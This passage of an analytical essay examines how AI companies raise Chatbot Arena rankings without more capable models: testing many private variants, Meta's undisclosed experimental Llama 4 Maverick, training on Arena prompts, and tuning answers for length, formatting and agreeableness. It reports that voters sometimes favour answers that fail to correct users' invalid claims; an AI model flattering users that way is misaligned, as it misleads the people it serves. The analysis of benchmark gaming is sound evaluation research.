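| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| 20 | 41 | 39 | 2 |

Votes cast after the release gradually remove only the lucky part of the gain, because they had no influence on which variant the company chose. In the table, the largest gains are almost entirely real, since luck matters less when some variants are clearly better than others.

### How many variants companies test

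In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues tried to count each provider's private variants on Arena. They collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, at about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. Arena discards votes from conversations like these, so the battles should not have affected the scores.

| Provider | Private variants on the main leaderboard | Additional ones on the vision leaderboard |
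|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Alibaba, Reka, StepFun | 1 each | 0 |

Meta's variants appeared in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and the one it made public entered the leaderboard in second place. The four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard were part of the researchers' own experiments. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

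The counts are approximate. Another 14 anonymous models did not name their developer when asked, and the answers models give to that question can be wrong. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The scrape also covered only three months, so it would understate how much a company usually tests if that company had no launch coming up. The list doesn't show how many of Meta's 27 variants were candidates for the same place on the leaderboard. If they included models of different sizes, the N for any one release would be lower.

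Both sides of the dispute over this paper had something at stake. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which makes the Command and Aya models and competes on Arena. Arena works with the companies it ranks and had just announced plans to sell them services. A later TechCrunch article was titled *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Readers can still check many of the disputed claims with arithmetic.

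### A hundred points or eleven

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 to see how much a provider could gain by choosing the best. Their paper gives two incompatible results. Its summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20.

The larger figure seems to be left over from an earlier draft. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, disputes a claim of 100 points for 20 variants, so the researchers apparently halved the estimate later without changing the summary. The abstract of the version they presented at NeurIPS gives no figure in points.

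A gain of 100 points from testing 10 variants would be hard to believe. It would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among the measured scores, and the best and worst variants would typically be 200 points apart. A company could probably reject a variant so much weaker than the best without public votes.

A gain of 50 points from 20 variants is more plausible but still looks somewhat high. In an appendix, the researchers use a spread of 20 points in true scores as an example. They calculate the gain with √(2 ln N), an approximation that is too large when N, the number of variants, is small. For 20 variants it gives 2.45, but the exact multiplier is 1.87. With 3,000 votes per variant, the approximation gives a gain of 51 points and the exact multiplier gives 39.

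LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily and that their result depends on it. LMArena ran its own simulation of identical submissions, based on real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

The 11-point gain fits the theory. The multiplier for 50 variants is 2.25, which implies a standard error of 11 / 2.25, or about 5 points. Arena's published intervals from early 2025 give nearly the same value. Analytics Vidhya's *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena* (2025) reports a margin of about 6.5 points on 7,829 votes for an early version of xAI's Grok-3. Scaling that margin to 3,000 votes gives a standard error of 5.4 points and a best-of-50 gain of 12.

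The two sides therefore roughly agree on the size of the gain from luck. The researchers' appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, which falls to about 14 with the exact multiplier. Ties probably explain most of the remaining difference, because they reduce the random error and the appendix leaves them out.

LMArena calls the boost "minimal", but 11 points is more than many leads, including Anthropic's 8-point lead over xAI in March 2026 and Gemini 4 Carbon's 4-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon that November. Even the 3 points expected from choosing between two identical variants could decide a contest as close as the one between the two Gemini models.

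### The test with Cohere's models

The researchers also tried the strategy on Arena itself. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena they were identical, and two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B.

| Model | Score | Margin of error | Models ranked between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B, copy 1 | 1052 | +21/−22 | 4 |
| Aya Vision 8B, copy 2 | 1069 | +19/−23 | |
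| Aya Vision 32B, variant 1 | 1059 | +18/−23 | 9 |
| Aya Vision 32B, variant 2 | 1097 | +29/−25 | |

LMArena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That's true, since the gap was 17 points, give or take 30, and two identical models with margins this wide would differ by about 12 points on average. But it doesn't answer the researchers' point that a provider can take advantage of ordinary noise by publishing the copy that happened to score higher.

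The test exaggerates how much a leading model could expect to gain from luck. Judging by the margins, each copy received about 1,000 votes, and the standard errors were about 11 points, twice the value implied by LMArena's simulation. LMArena said at the time that it announced models tested before release only after they had received 2,000 votes.

The two different variants scored 38 points apart, give or take 34, so voters probably preferred one to the other. Taken at face value, this gap implies a spread in true scores of roughly 25 to 30 points among Cohere's final candidates, more than the researchers' example of 20. But one pair of models is far too little to estimate a spread from, and the researchers chose variants that were good at different things.

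### Is choosing a better variant a distortion?

LMArena and the researchers disagree most about the part of the gain that comes from real differences between variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* treats it as bias that remains however many votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7* calls it "not a problem", because helping companies choose their best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

LMArena is right about the published model. If voters really prefer the chosen variant, its high score is accurate, and the average quality of the discarded variants doesn't matter to anyone using it. The researchers' proof shows only that the best of several variants is expected to beat a typical one, not that the best one's score is wrong once enough new votes have come in.

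Their argument is stronger for comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies each have ten candidates with a spread of 20 points. One tests them all on Arena and releases the best, and the other chooses without testing on Arena. The first gains about 31 points on average, so it could lead even if its candidates were typically 25 points worse. Its higher score would reflect better information about Arena's voters as much as better technology, so a change of leader may not mean that one company's technology has overtaken another's.

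The two sides also disagree about whether companies had the same opportunity to test. Singh and colleagues say an undisclosed policy of allowing multiple private tests benefited a few preferred providers. LMArena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies like xAI or OpenAI. The researchers listed six Cohere variants, so either their scrape missed some or LMArena counted over a longer period.

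The tests were publicly known, since Willison (2024) quoted the rules on his blog that April. But in its reply, LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that providers could test multiple variants. A company that had read the 2024 rules could reasonably have thought it was supposed to submit only one model. Equal access does little for companies that don't know about it, and large companies with more candidates would benefit more even if every company knew.

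### How an inflated debut adds lead changes

Best-of-N selection affects turnover because luck fades after a model has already taken first place. Consider an invented example in which the current leader has a true score of 1500 and so many votes that its measured score barely moves. A rival's new model has a true score of 1495. The rival chose it from 27 equally good variants, each with 3,000 votes, and it enters the table 10 points too high. If Arena keeps the old votes and adds new ones, the average result is:

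| New votes after release | New model's score | Model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1505 | New model |
| 1,500 | 1502 | New model |
| 3,000 | 1500 | Tied |
| 6,000 | 1498 | Old leader |

The new model takes the lead and then drops back below the old leader. This adds two lead changes, both between providers, although the old leader was the better model throughout. At Argon's rate of about 450 votes a day, the false lead would last about a week.

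A count based on saved copies of the table would include both changes, so brief leads like this one may have lowered Arena's average of 35 days.

Selecting the best-scoring variant can also hide a lead change. If the current leader's score is inflated, a slightly better model may rank second until that score comes down. If both companies test the same number of variants, much of the advantage cancels out. Extra lead changes are most likely when a newly selected model enters just above an older one whose inflated score has already come down.

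It's hard to identify individual cases from the scores alone. Argon's 5-point drop in autumn 2026, for example, is about what selection from a few similar variants would produce, but it is also within the model's margin of error.

### The swaps of November 2024

Google and OpenAI took turns at the top of Arena several times in late 2024:

| Date | Model | Provider | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Gemini-Exp-1114 | Google | Joint first with OpenAI |
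| 20 November | ChatGPT-4o (November version) | OpenAI | First |
| 21 November | Gemini-Exp-1121 | Google | Joint first with OpenAI |
| 6 December | Gemini-Exp-1206 | Google | First |

Singh and colleagues see the November swaps as a sign of parallel testing. They argue that building and refining a model takes so long that one company is unlikely to reach first place twice in a week unless it has several variants on Arena at the same time. Their scrape began only in January 2025, so they have no count of private variants for November.

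Google must at least have had its second model, Gemini-Exp-1121, ready before OpenAI's launch, and the model was probably already on Arena by then. It appeared in the table one day after OpenAI's model. Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model* reports that Gemini-Exp-1114 collected more than 6,000 votes in a week of testing. At that rate, the 2,000 votes that LMArena said it required would take a little over two days.

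Google may have finished testing the first model before submitting a later version from the same project, rather than testing the two side by side. Gemini-Exp-1206 followed only two weeks later, which is consistent with Google regularly releasing improved versions of one model. The public table would look the same in either case.

Voters seem to have preferred the newer of Google's two November models, and luck is unlikely to explain most of the difference in scores. Gemini-Exp-1121 scored 20 points higher than its predecessor, according to an Arena post quoted in TestingCatalog's *Google AI Studio unveils experimental model now ranked 1 on LMArena* (2024). With several thousand votes for each model, that gap is around three times its standard error.

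Some observers thought the companies were timing their launches against each other. *OpenAI and Google playing leapfrog*, in the newsletter What's brewing in AI, suggested that OpenAI had released its model to take back first place and that Google "knew what was coming". It offers no inside evidence, but Google could have had some warning, because anyone using Arena could come across an anonymous model and guess who had made it. If this explanation is right, private testing gave both companies models they could release at short notice, but it didn't create the rivalry.

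The number of lead changes also depends on the ranking rule. An OpenAI model held or shared first place from 14 November until Gemini-Exp-1206 arrived on 6 December. Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024) reported that Google had then overtaken OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings* reports that Gemini-Exp-1114 won exactly half its battles against GPT-4o and lost its lead once Arena adjusted for style. Gemini-Exp-1121 ranked second with that adjustment. A count that included only outright leads, or that used the style-controlled table, would show no change to Google that November.

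### The leaders of March 2025

Singh and colleagues give a second example, from early March 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 reached the top on the same day. Heavy selection seems unlikely in this case, because they found only one private variant from xAI and two from OpenAI on the main leaderboard. Choosing the higher-scoring of two equally good variants would add about 3 points.

The list may be incomplete for xAI. Analytics Vidhya reports that xAI tested an early Grok-3 under the name "chocolate", but the researchers don't list it among the private variants. They may have missed it, or recorded it under the public name it received in February. An extra variant or two would add only a few points.

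A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's model and the new Grok-3 version came out within days of each other and needed a similar number of votes, so they could easily have entered the table together. The Grok-3 version is dated 24 February, and OpenAI's model has 27 February in its name. The researchers' scrape lists OpenAI's model as public on 28 February, when it appeared in 34 of the 100 battles they collected. By 3 March it had more than 3,200 votes, according to Sharma's *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!* (2025).

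Neither GPT-4.5 nor Grok-3 clearly displaced the other. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* describes Grok-3 as tied for first overall. GPT-4.5 had about 3,200 votes, which would have given its score a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, too wide to separate two models this close.

Later that month, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place by 40 points after testing under the name "nebula" (Sharma, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump*). Nebula is one of the ten Google variants on the researchers' list. If all ten had been equally good candidates for this release, luck would have added about 8 points, leaving a lead of more than 30. Testing may have helped Google find a variant that voters liked, but luck alone can't have produced a lead that size.

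### The rules since 2025

Arena has changed its rules since these disputes, but it still lets companies choose which variant to release after seeing the scores. In April 2025, after Meta had listed a customised version of Llama 4, LMArena promised to update its policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Later that spring, it said in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it planned to mark a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

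The "preliminary" tag that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 is broader because it applies regardless of how many variants the company tested. The rule doesn't specify how many new votes a model needs before it loses the tag.

The number matters if Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation. If luck added 10 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, the score would still be 6 points too high after 2,000 new votes. Reducing the error to 1 point would take 27,000 new votes, or two months at Argon's rate, which is longer than most models stay in first place. LMArena's statement that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" is therefore too optimistic for counting leads.

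A score based only on votes cast after release would not be biased upwards by selection, since the company could not have used those votes to choose the variant, but it would be noisier at first. Arena did something similar with some of Claude Fable 5's scores in July 2026, though it didn't say that selection was the reason.

Arena has also made it harder for providers to release a different model from the one it tested. Its April 2026 policy lets a provider put a model on the leaderboard with a preliminary score shortly before public release, if the provider confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. The provider must also release the model within two weeks. If Arena finds that the released model differs, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

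The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, explicitly allows providers to test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints". Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score. For unreleased models, the provider can still withdraw a variant, and Arena still shares the results only with the provider.

Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish the scores of all tested variants, limit the number per provider, and have companies disclose how many they had tested before a launch. The current policy requires none of this. Someone counting lead changes can wait to record a change until the new leader loses its preliminary tag, but can't work out how much of the model's debut score was luck without knowing how many variants the company tried.

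## The Llama 4 case

Private testing normally ends with the provider releasing one of the models it tested. In April 2025, Meta advertised the Arena score of one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model but released a different version. The advertised version ranked second, and the released one ranked 32nd.

### April 2025

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April, after testing as many as 27 private variants on Arena. It released two models, Scout and Maverick, with open weights, so anyone could download and run them. The summary at the top of Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promoted Maverick as offering excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The announcement did not explain that the experimental version was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

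The score put the experimental version of Maverick in second place. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* places it "just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro", and Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* gives the same order. Any account that puts Maverick in first place is mistaken. The ranking rule of the time allowed ties, but Maverick didn't share first place.

People who downloaded and ran Maverick soon noticed that it behaved differently from the version on Arena. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, the difference remained even with Meta's recommended system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts. Lambert found the explanation in Meta's announcement, called it "sneaky", and complained that Meta had not released the model behind its flagship result. Willison had also missed the wording,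 and added a correction to his post.

About two days after the launch, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and said it would add the downloadable version to the site. In its statement, which Willison quotes, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy did not match what LMArena expected of providers, and that Meta should have been more open about customising the model to appeal to human voters.

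A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "a chat optimized version we experimented with", which "also performs well" on LMArena. The spokesperson said Meta had now released its open version and would see how developers customised it. This reply, quoted by AiNews, confirms that there were two versions. It also makes the high Arena score sound like a side effect, which is hard to reconcile with what LMArena said about the customisation and with what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said later.

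By 11 April, the downloadable version was in 32nd place on the leaderboard, according to a post from that day reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. In the podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg* later that spring, Patel put it at 35th. New models entering above it could easily account for the three-place drop.

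| Version of Maverick | Arena text ranking | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Main table, at launch | 2 |
| Experimental | With style control | 5 |
| Downloadable | Main table, 11 April | 32 |
| Downloadable | Main table, later that spring | 35 |

### Why it added no lead change

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been in first place since late March and stayed there throughout the dispute. The experimental Maverick therefore did not change which model or provider led Arena, although it held second place for a few days while the public could not download it.

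The experimental Maverick missed first place partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out 11 days before Llama 4. If Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro a few weeks later, the experimental Maverick would probably have taken first place, or at least shared it. The previous leader would then have returned to the top once LMArena decided to rank only the downloadable version. A count based on saved copies of the table would have included two provider changes, both caused by a model that Meta never released.

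### How the answers differed

The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoji, according to The Decoder, which looked at the battles LMArena had released. The downloadable version was more concise and had a plainer tone.

Some readers of the battles thought the voters had chosen badly. A Beebom reporter, writing in *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, was baffled that voters consistently preferred answers that were "often incorrect and overly verbose". This was one person's informal reading, and unlike the voters, the reporter knew which model had written each answer and that Meta's model was under suspicion. A proper check would have had experts grade the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

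Length and formatting don't seem to explain most of the gap between the two versions. Style control, which adjusts for both, moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd without that adjustment, which might have changed its rank too.

Tone may explain some of the rest. In a later analysis, Arena extended style control to cover emoji and sentiment. It counted the emoji in each answer and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. After Arena added these measures to the statistical fit, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

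In the same data, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which is the win rate a 100-point lead would produce. Arena warns that the analysis is observational, and better answers may also tend to be more positive, so cheerfulness alone may not be worth 100 points.

Luck is unlikely to have played much part, since picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add only about 10 points, and the two versions were visibly different. Meta's announcement describes how the company trained the downloadable Maverick, but not what it changed to make the experimental one.

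The case complicates an argument LMArena made a few weeks later in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that any sizeable gain in Arena score "has to come from substantial model improvements". Voters much preferred the experimental Maverick, so in that sense it was an improvement. But Meta had made it by customising a model it already had, and chose to give developers the other version. A reader who took second place to mean that Meta had nearly caught up with Google's technology would have been misled, even if every vote was sincere.

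### What people at Meta said later

When Patel asked why the downloadable Maverick ranked so low, Zuckerberg said that many benchmarks were "quite easily gameable" and that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of Arena. He said the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

He had a reason to play down the rankings, since he was explaining a poor result. But he also admitted that the score his company had advertised came from tuning for the test, which makes that part of his account more believable. Whether the tuning was "relatively easy" is harder to judge. Meta's 27 private variants suggest many attempts, though some may have been for other models.

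Zuckerberg also argued that Arena rewards the wrong things, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he called a great model even though it was not near the top. He said that trying too hard to do well on such rankings had "led us astray" because it hadn't produced the versions that people used most and liked best in Meta's assistant. Meta would therefore rely mainly on what users of its products valued. That may be a sensible way to build an assistant, but, as Patel pointed out, it gives outsiders no way to compare Meta's models with other companies' models.

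Yann LeCun gave a harsher account in January 2026, when he was leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to found a company. He told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. If so, Zuckerberg was much angrier in private than he sounded in the interview with Patel.

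LeCun referred to benchmarks in the plural, so other scores that Meta published for Llama 4, besides the one from Arena, may also have come from specially chosen versions. It isn't clear from the quoted remarks which scores were affected or by how much.

### The allegation about test data

A separate and more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions used to test it. A model trained this way can score well by reproducing answers from its training data, even if it can't solve similar problems.

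The rumour seems to have started with an anonymous post on a Chinese website, which Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes in translation. The writer, supposedly a Meta employee who had resigned, said the model still lagged well behind the best open models after repeated training. According to the post, company leaders then suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into the later stages of training to make the results look acceptable.

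ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's vice-president of generative AI, called the claim "simply not true" and said Meta "would never do that". Fortune (2026) still brought up the episode in July 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1.

The anonymous post is weak evidence that Llama 4 was trained on test questions, and the denial doesn't settle the question because it came from the executive responsible for the model. LeCun's comments don't confirm the allegation, though they are easy to read that way. Using different models for different benchmarks is misleading, but it doesn't require training any of them on the test questions.

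The drop from second to 32nd place on Arena doesn't support the allegation of training on test data either. The two results came from different models, which is enough to explain the difference. Arena also has no fixed set of questions to memorise, and LMArena says that around 70% of its prompts each month are fresh. Evidence for the allegation would have to come from the fixed tests, for example if Maverick did much worse on newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty.

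### What Arena changed

LMArena blamed Meta for misreading its policy, but the policy should arguably have kept the experimental version off the leaderboard. The rules, which LMSYS had last updated in May 2024, allowed only models that outsiders could download, access through an API (a connection for other companies' software) or use as a public service. The experimental version was not available for download. Meta had put Llama 4 into its own assistant, which would have counted as a public service, but it is unclear from the announcement which version the assistant used.

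Another rule may explain how the model got onto the leaderboard. If a provider released a model while LMArena was testing it privately, LMArena immediately treated it as a public model. When Meta released Maverick, LMArena may have assumed it was the version being tested, even though that version had "Experimental" in its name. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

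Despite LMArena's promise in April to update the policy, the wording on matching listed and released models changed slowly:

| Version of the policy | Models allowed on the leaderboard | Rule on matching the released model |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Open weights, public API or public service | None stated |
| Mid-2025 | The same, if "generally available to the public" | None stated for a provider's own models |
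| April 2026 | The same, plus models released early on Arena | Written confirmation for early releases; removal if the models differ |
| Autumn 2026 | As in April, but only providers' own models, available worldwide | The same as in April |

The mid-2025 version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, required companies that offered access to other companies' models to disclose which models they were using and keep the service unchanged while it was listed. The policy set no similar condition for a company like Meta that submitted its own model.

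Around the same time, in a post about *The Leaderboard Illusion*, quoted by Willison, LMArena said it published scores only for the model that a provider "release[s] publicly". That was the aim of the policy, but the description left out the Llama 4 case. A few weeks earlier, the second-placed model on LMArena's table had been one that Meta had not released for download.

The written confirmation that Arena required by April 2026 addresses the problem much more directly, though the policy doesn't mention Llama 4. Arena requires it only for models that join the leaderboard before their public release, and for other models relies on the requirement that the public can use them. Providers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days, so a company can't put up a special version for the launch and withdraw it a week later.

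The same model can behave differently under different system prompts, and the April 2026 policy let providers choose the prompt for testing a public model. A prompt asking for warm, detailed answers could reproduce some of the experimental Maverick's style. The sentence letting providers choose the prompt is missing from the version of the policy Arena had online in the autumn. Neither version prevents a provider from tuning a model to please Arena's voters, as long as it releases the same model to everyone else.

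## Other ways to gain rank without a more capable model

Developers can raise a model's rank without making it better at hard tasks by tuning it to please voters, or by training it on the questions that Arena's visitors ask or the public tests in a composite index. Arena's choices about which models to show also give some providers an advantage. These practices affect turnover differently, because some help the same companies for years while others only briefly raise one model's rank.

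### Tuning to voters' tastes

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly different traits of an answer were associated with winning votes on Chatbot Arena. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and wordiness 0.16, both higher than factual correctness at 0.11. Confident statements scored 0.10, while conciseness scored −0.09 and admitting uncertainty −0.05. Voters do reward correct answers, but checking facts takes more work than noticing formatting.

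The style-control coefficients from LMSYS give a rough idea of how many rating points style could add. If their scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, the length coefficient of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has about 28% better odds of winning, equivalent to a 43-point lead. The same difference in bold text adds only 3 points. A model would need that much extra length in every battle to gain the full 43 points, and some of the gain would be deserved if longer answers are also more complete.

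Tone seems to matter much less than length. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) found that the coefficient for a very positive tone was about an eighth of the coefficient for length, and that the coefficient for emoji was slightly negative. Very positive answers do beat neutral ones, but probably in large part because of their length or the models that tend to write them.

Flattery is harder to measure, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader to examine 12,759 Arena votes on conversations in which the user had made a claim. The winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 points for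 moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. On those invalid claims, then, voters often preferred answers that failed to correct them.

That preference isn't universal. In another dataset, whose annotators were recruited in five countries to study differences in values, the gap on invalid moral claims was −2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the general preference for agreement is weak and depends on who is judging and what they are judging.

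Even a weak preference for agreeable answers could decide a close contest. When two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Claims came up in roughly a quarter of the sampled conversations, assuming the researchers drew their full sample of 50,000. If agreeableness itself caused the wins, a model that was always the more agreeable one would gain about 16 points overall. No real model would always be more agreeable than every rival, but half the gain would still exceed Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026.

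### How much style control removes

Style control can remove much of the advantage from length and formatting, but the standard version doesn't measure agreement with the user. The effect of style control on first place has varied between arenas.

When LMSYS adjusted Chatbot Arena's 2024 rankings for the length and formatting of responses, the overall leader stayed the same, but lower ranks depended on which traits it adjusted for. Claude 3 Opus rose to 10th when LMSYS adjusted for both, but ranked 14th when it adjusted for length alone and 8th when it adjusted for formatting alone.

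The leader did change on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first on the live table and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,000 of the site's votes and found that adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third to 24th. Each additional standard deviation of bold text was associated with 30% better odds of winning a vote in conversations with one question, but only 7% better odds in longer ones. People who keep talking to a model may pay less attention to its formatting, but they may also ask different kinds of questions.

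*RSI Arena* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a small arena for models that other AI systems had trained. Without style control, a model from NVIDIA, included for comparison, led by 81 points. With style control, a model trained by Astra led by 7 points, effectively a tie. In a short extra round, voters still preferred NVIDIA's model to the Astra-trained one by 39 votes to 18.

An adjusted ranking isn't necessarily a better measure of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with the ECI for 38 models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for length and language as well. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be chance, but the results show no sign that removing style brings the ranking closer to capability, perhaps because better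 models also tend to organise their answers better.

How tuning affects turnover depends on whether rivals can copy it. A provider that tunes an otherwise ordinary model to show a trait voters like can take first place, then lose it once others copy the tuning or Arena adjusts for the trait. If all providers tune equally well, the gains cancel out and turnover stays about the same.

### Training on Arena's questions

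A provider can also train a model on questions from Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the benefit with an experiment on three copies of a small Cohere model, which differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. The researchers tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, where GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

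| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's scale, raising the win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% would add about 200 points. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the model learned to answer Arena's kind of question without gaining much knowledge.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a static test scored by an AI model, with no human votes, so the result isn't reliable evidence about Arena. The researchers had pointed out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained to do better on one will improve equally on the other. The training may have led the model to write in ways that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do.

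The experiment also started from a weak model, which had plenty of room to improve. A leading provider with millions of its own users already has similar questions to train on, so Arena's questions would probably add much less. A top model could plausibly still gain some points on Arena, but the 200-point gain doesn't show how many.

Recent Arena questions are useful to developers partly because people repeat them. Cohere's models received 197,217 conversations between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month cut the number by about 20% on average. In January, 7.3% of December's questions appeared again word for word. Arena has since strengthened its filter for common prompts, which limits the direct benefit of memorising them, but knowing the usual mix of topics would still help. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, for example,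 dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

### Unequal exposure

Access to this data has been very uneven. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, and that these two companies, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%. A company that serves its own model to Arena sees every question the model receives. A developer whose model runs on another company's service may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations involving its model.

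LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models, saying that open models' share was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because LMArena's also counts open-weight models, which people can download but whose training data or code may be private. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. A few companies still receive a large share under either count, since the open total includes Meta's open-weight models.

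Private testing adds to the difference. When Cohere increased its variants on Arena from one to three, the share of questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena also shows some models far more often than others. For each provider, the table gives the highest share of a day's battles that any one of its models took part in between January and March 2025.

| Provider | Highest daily share |
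|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | up to 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

These figures are peaks from small samples. OpenAI's 34% seems to be GPT-4.5's share of the 100 battles collected on the day it became public, so the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. Arena says it shows new models more often, so a peak on release day is expected, but the same policy could have applied to Reka's models.

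LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, because this improves the site for users. That is a reasonable way to run a free service that people visit for good answers. It also gives the providers of those models more data, which may help their next models succeed.

Extra battles make a model's score more precise and get the model into the table sooner, but they don't raise the score directly, because the Bradley–Terry model accounts for how many battles each model has had. A new model shown a tenth as often takes ten times as long to collect the same number of votes. A small provider's model could therefore miss its chance to lead if a stronger rival arrives before it is listed.

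### Retired models

Arena stops showing most models after a while. Its code officially listed 47 models as retired, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of 243 public models had almost vanished from battles without notice. This had happened to about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones.

Retiring a model can distort the rankings if the mix of questions is changing. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, model B won 90% of its battles against model D on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Most tasks were of the first kind at the start, and the mix then shifted towards the second. When D was retired halfway through, B's early wins still counted but it avoided most of the later losses, and the final order of all four models was wrong.

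A second simulation tested what happens when too few models face each other. It put the top three of seven models in the right order but the lower four in the wrong order. Arena has hundreds of models and frequent battles between current leaders, so its models are much better connected than those in either simulation. Retirement probably affects comparisons between old and new models more than it affects which model is first today.

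LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and Arena's changelog now sends readers to a public list of them.

### Defences against vote manipulation

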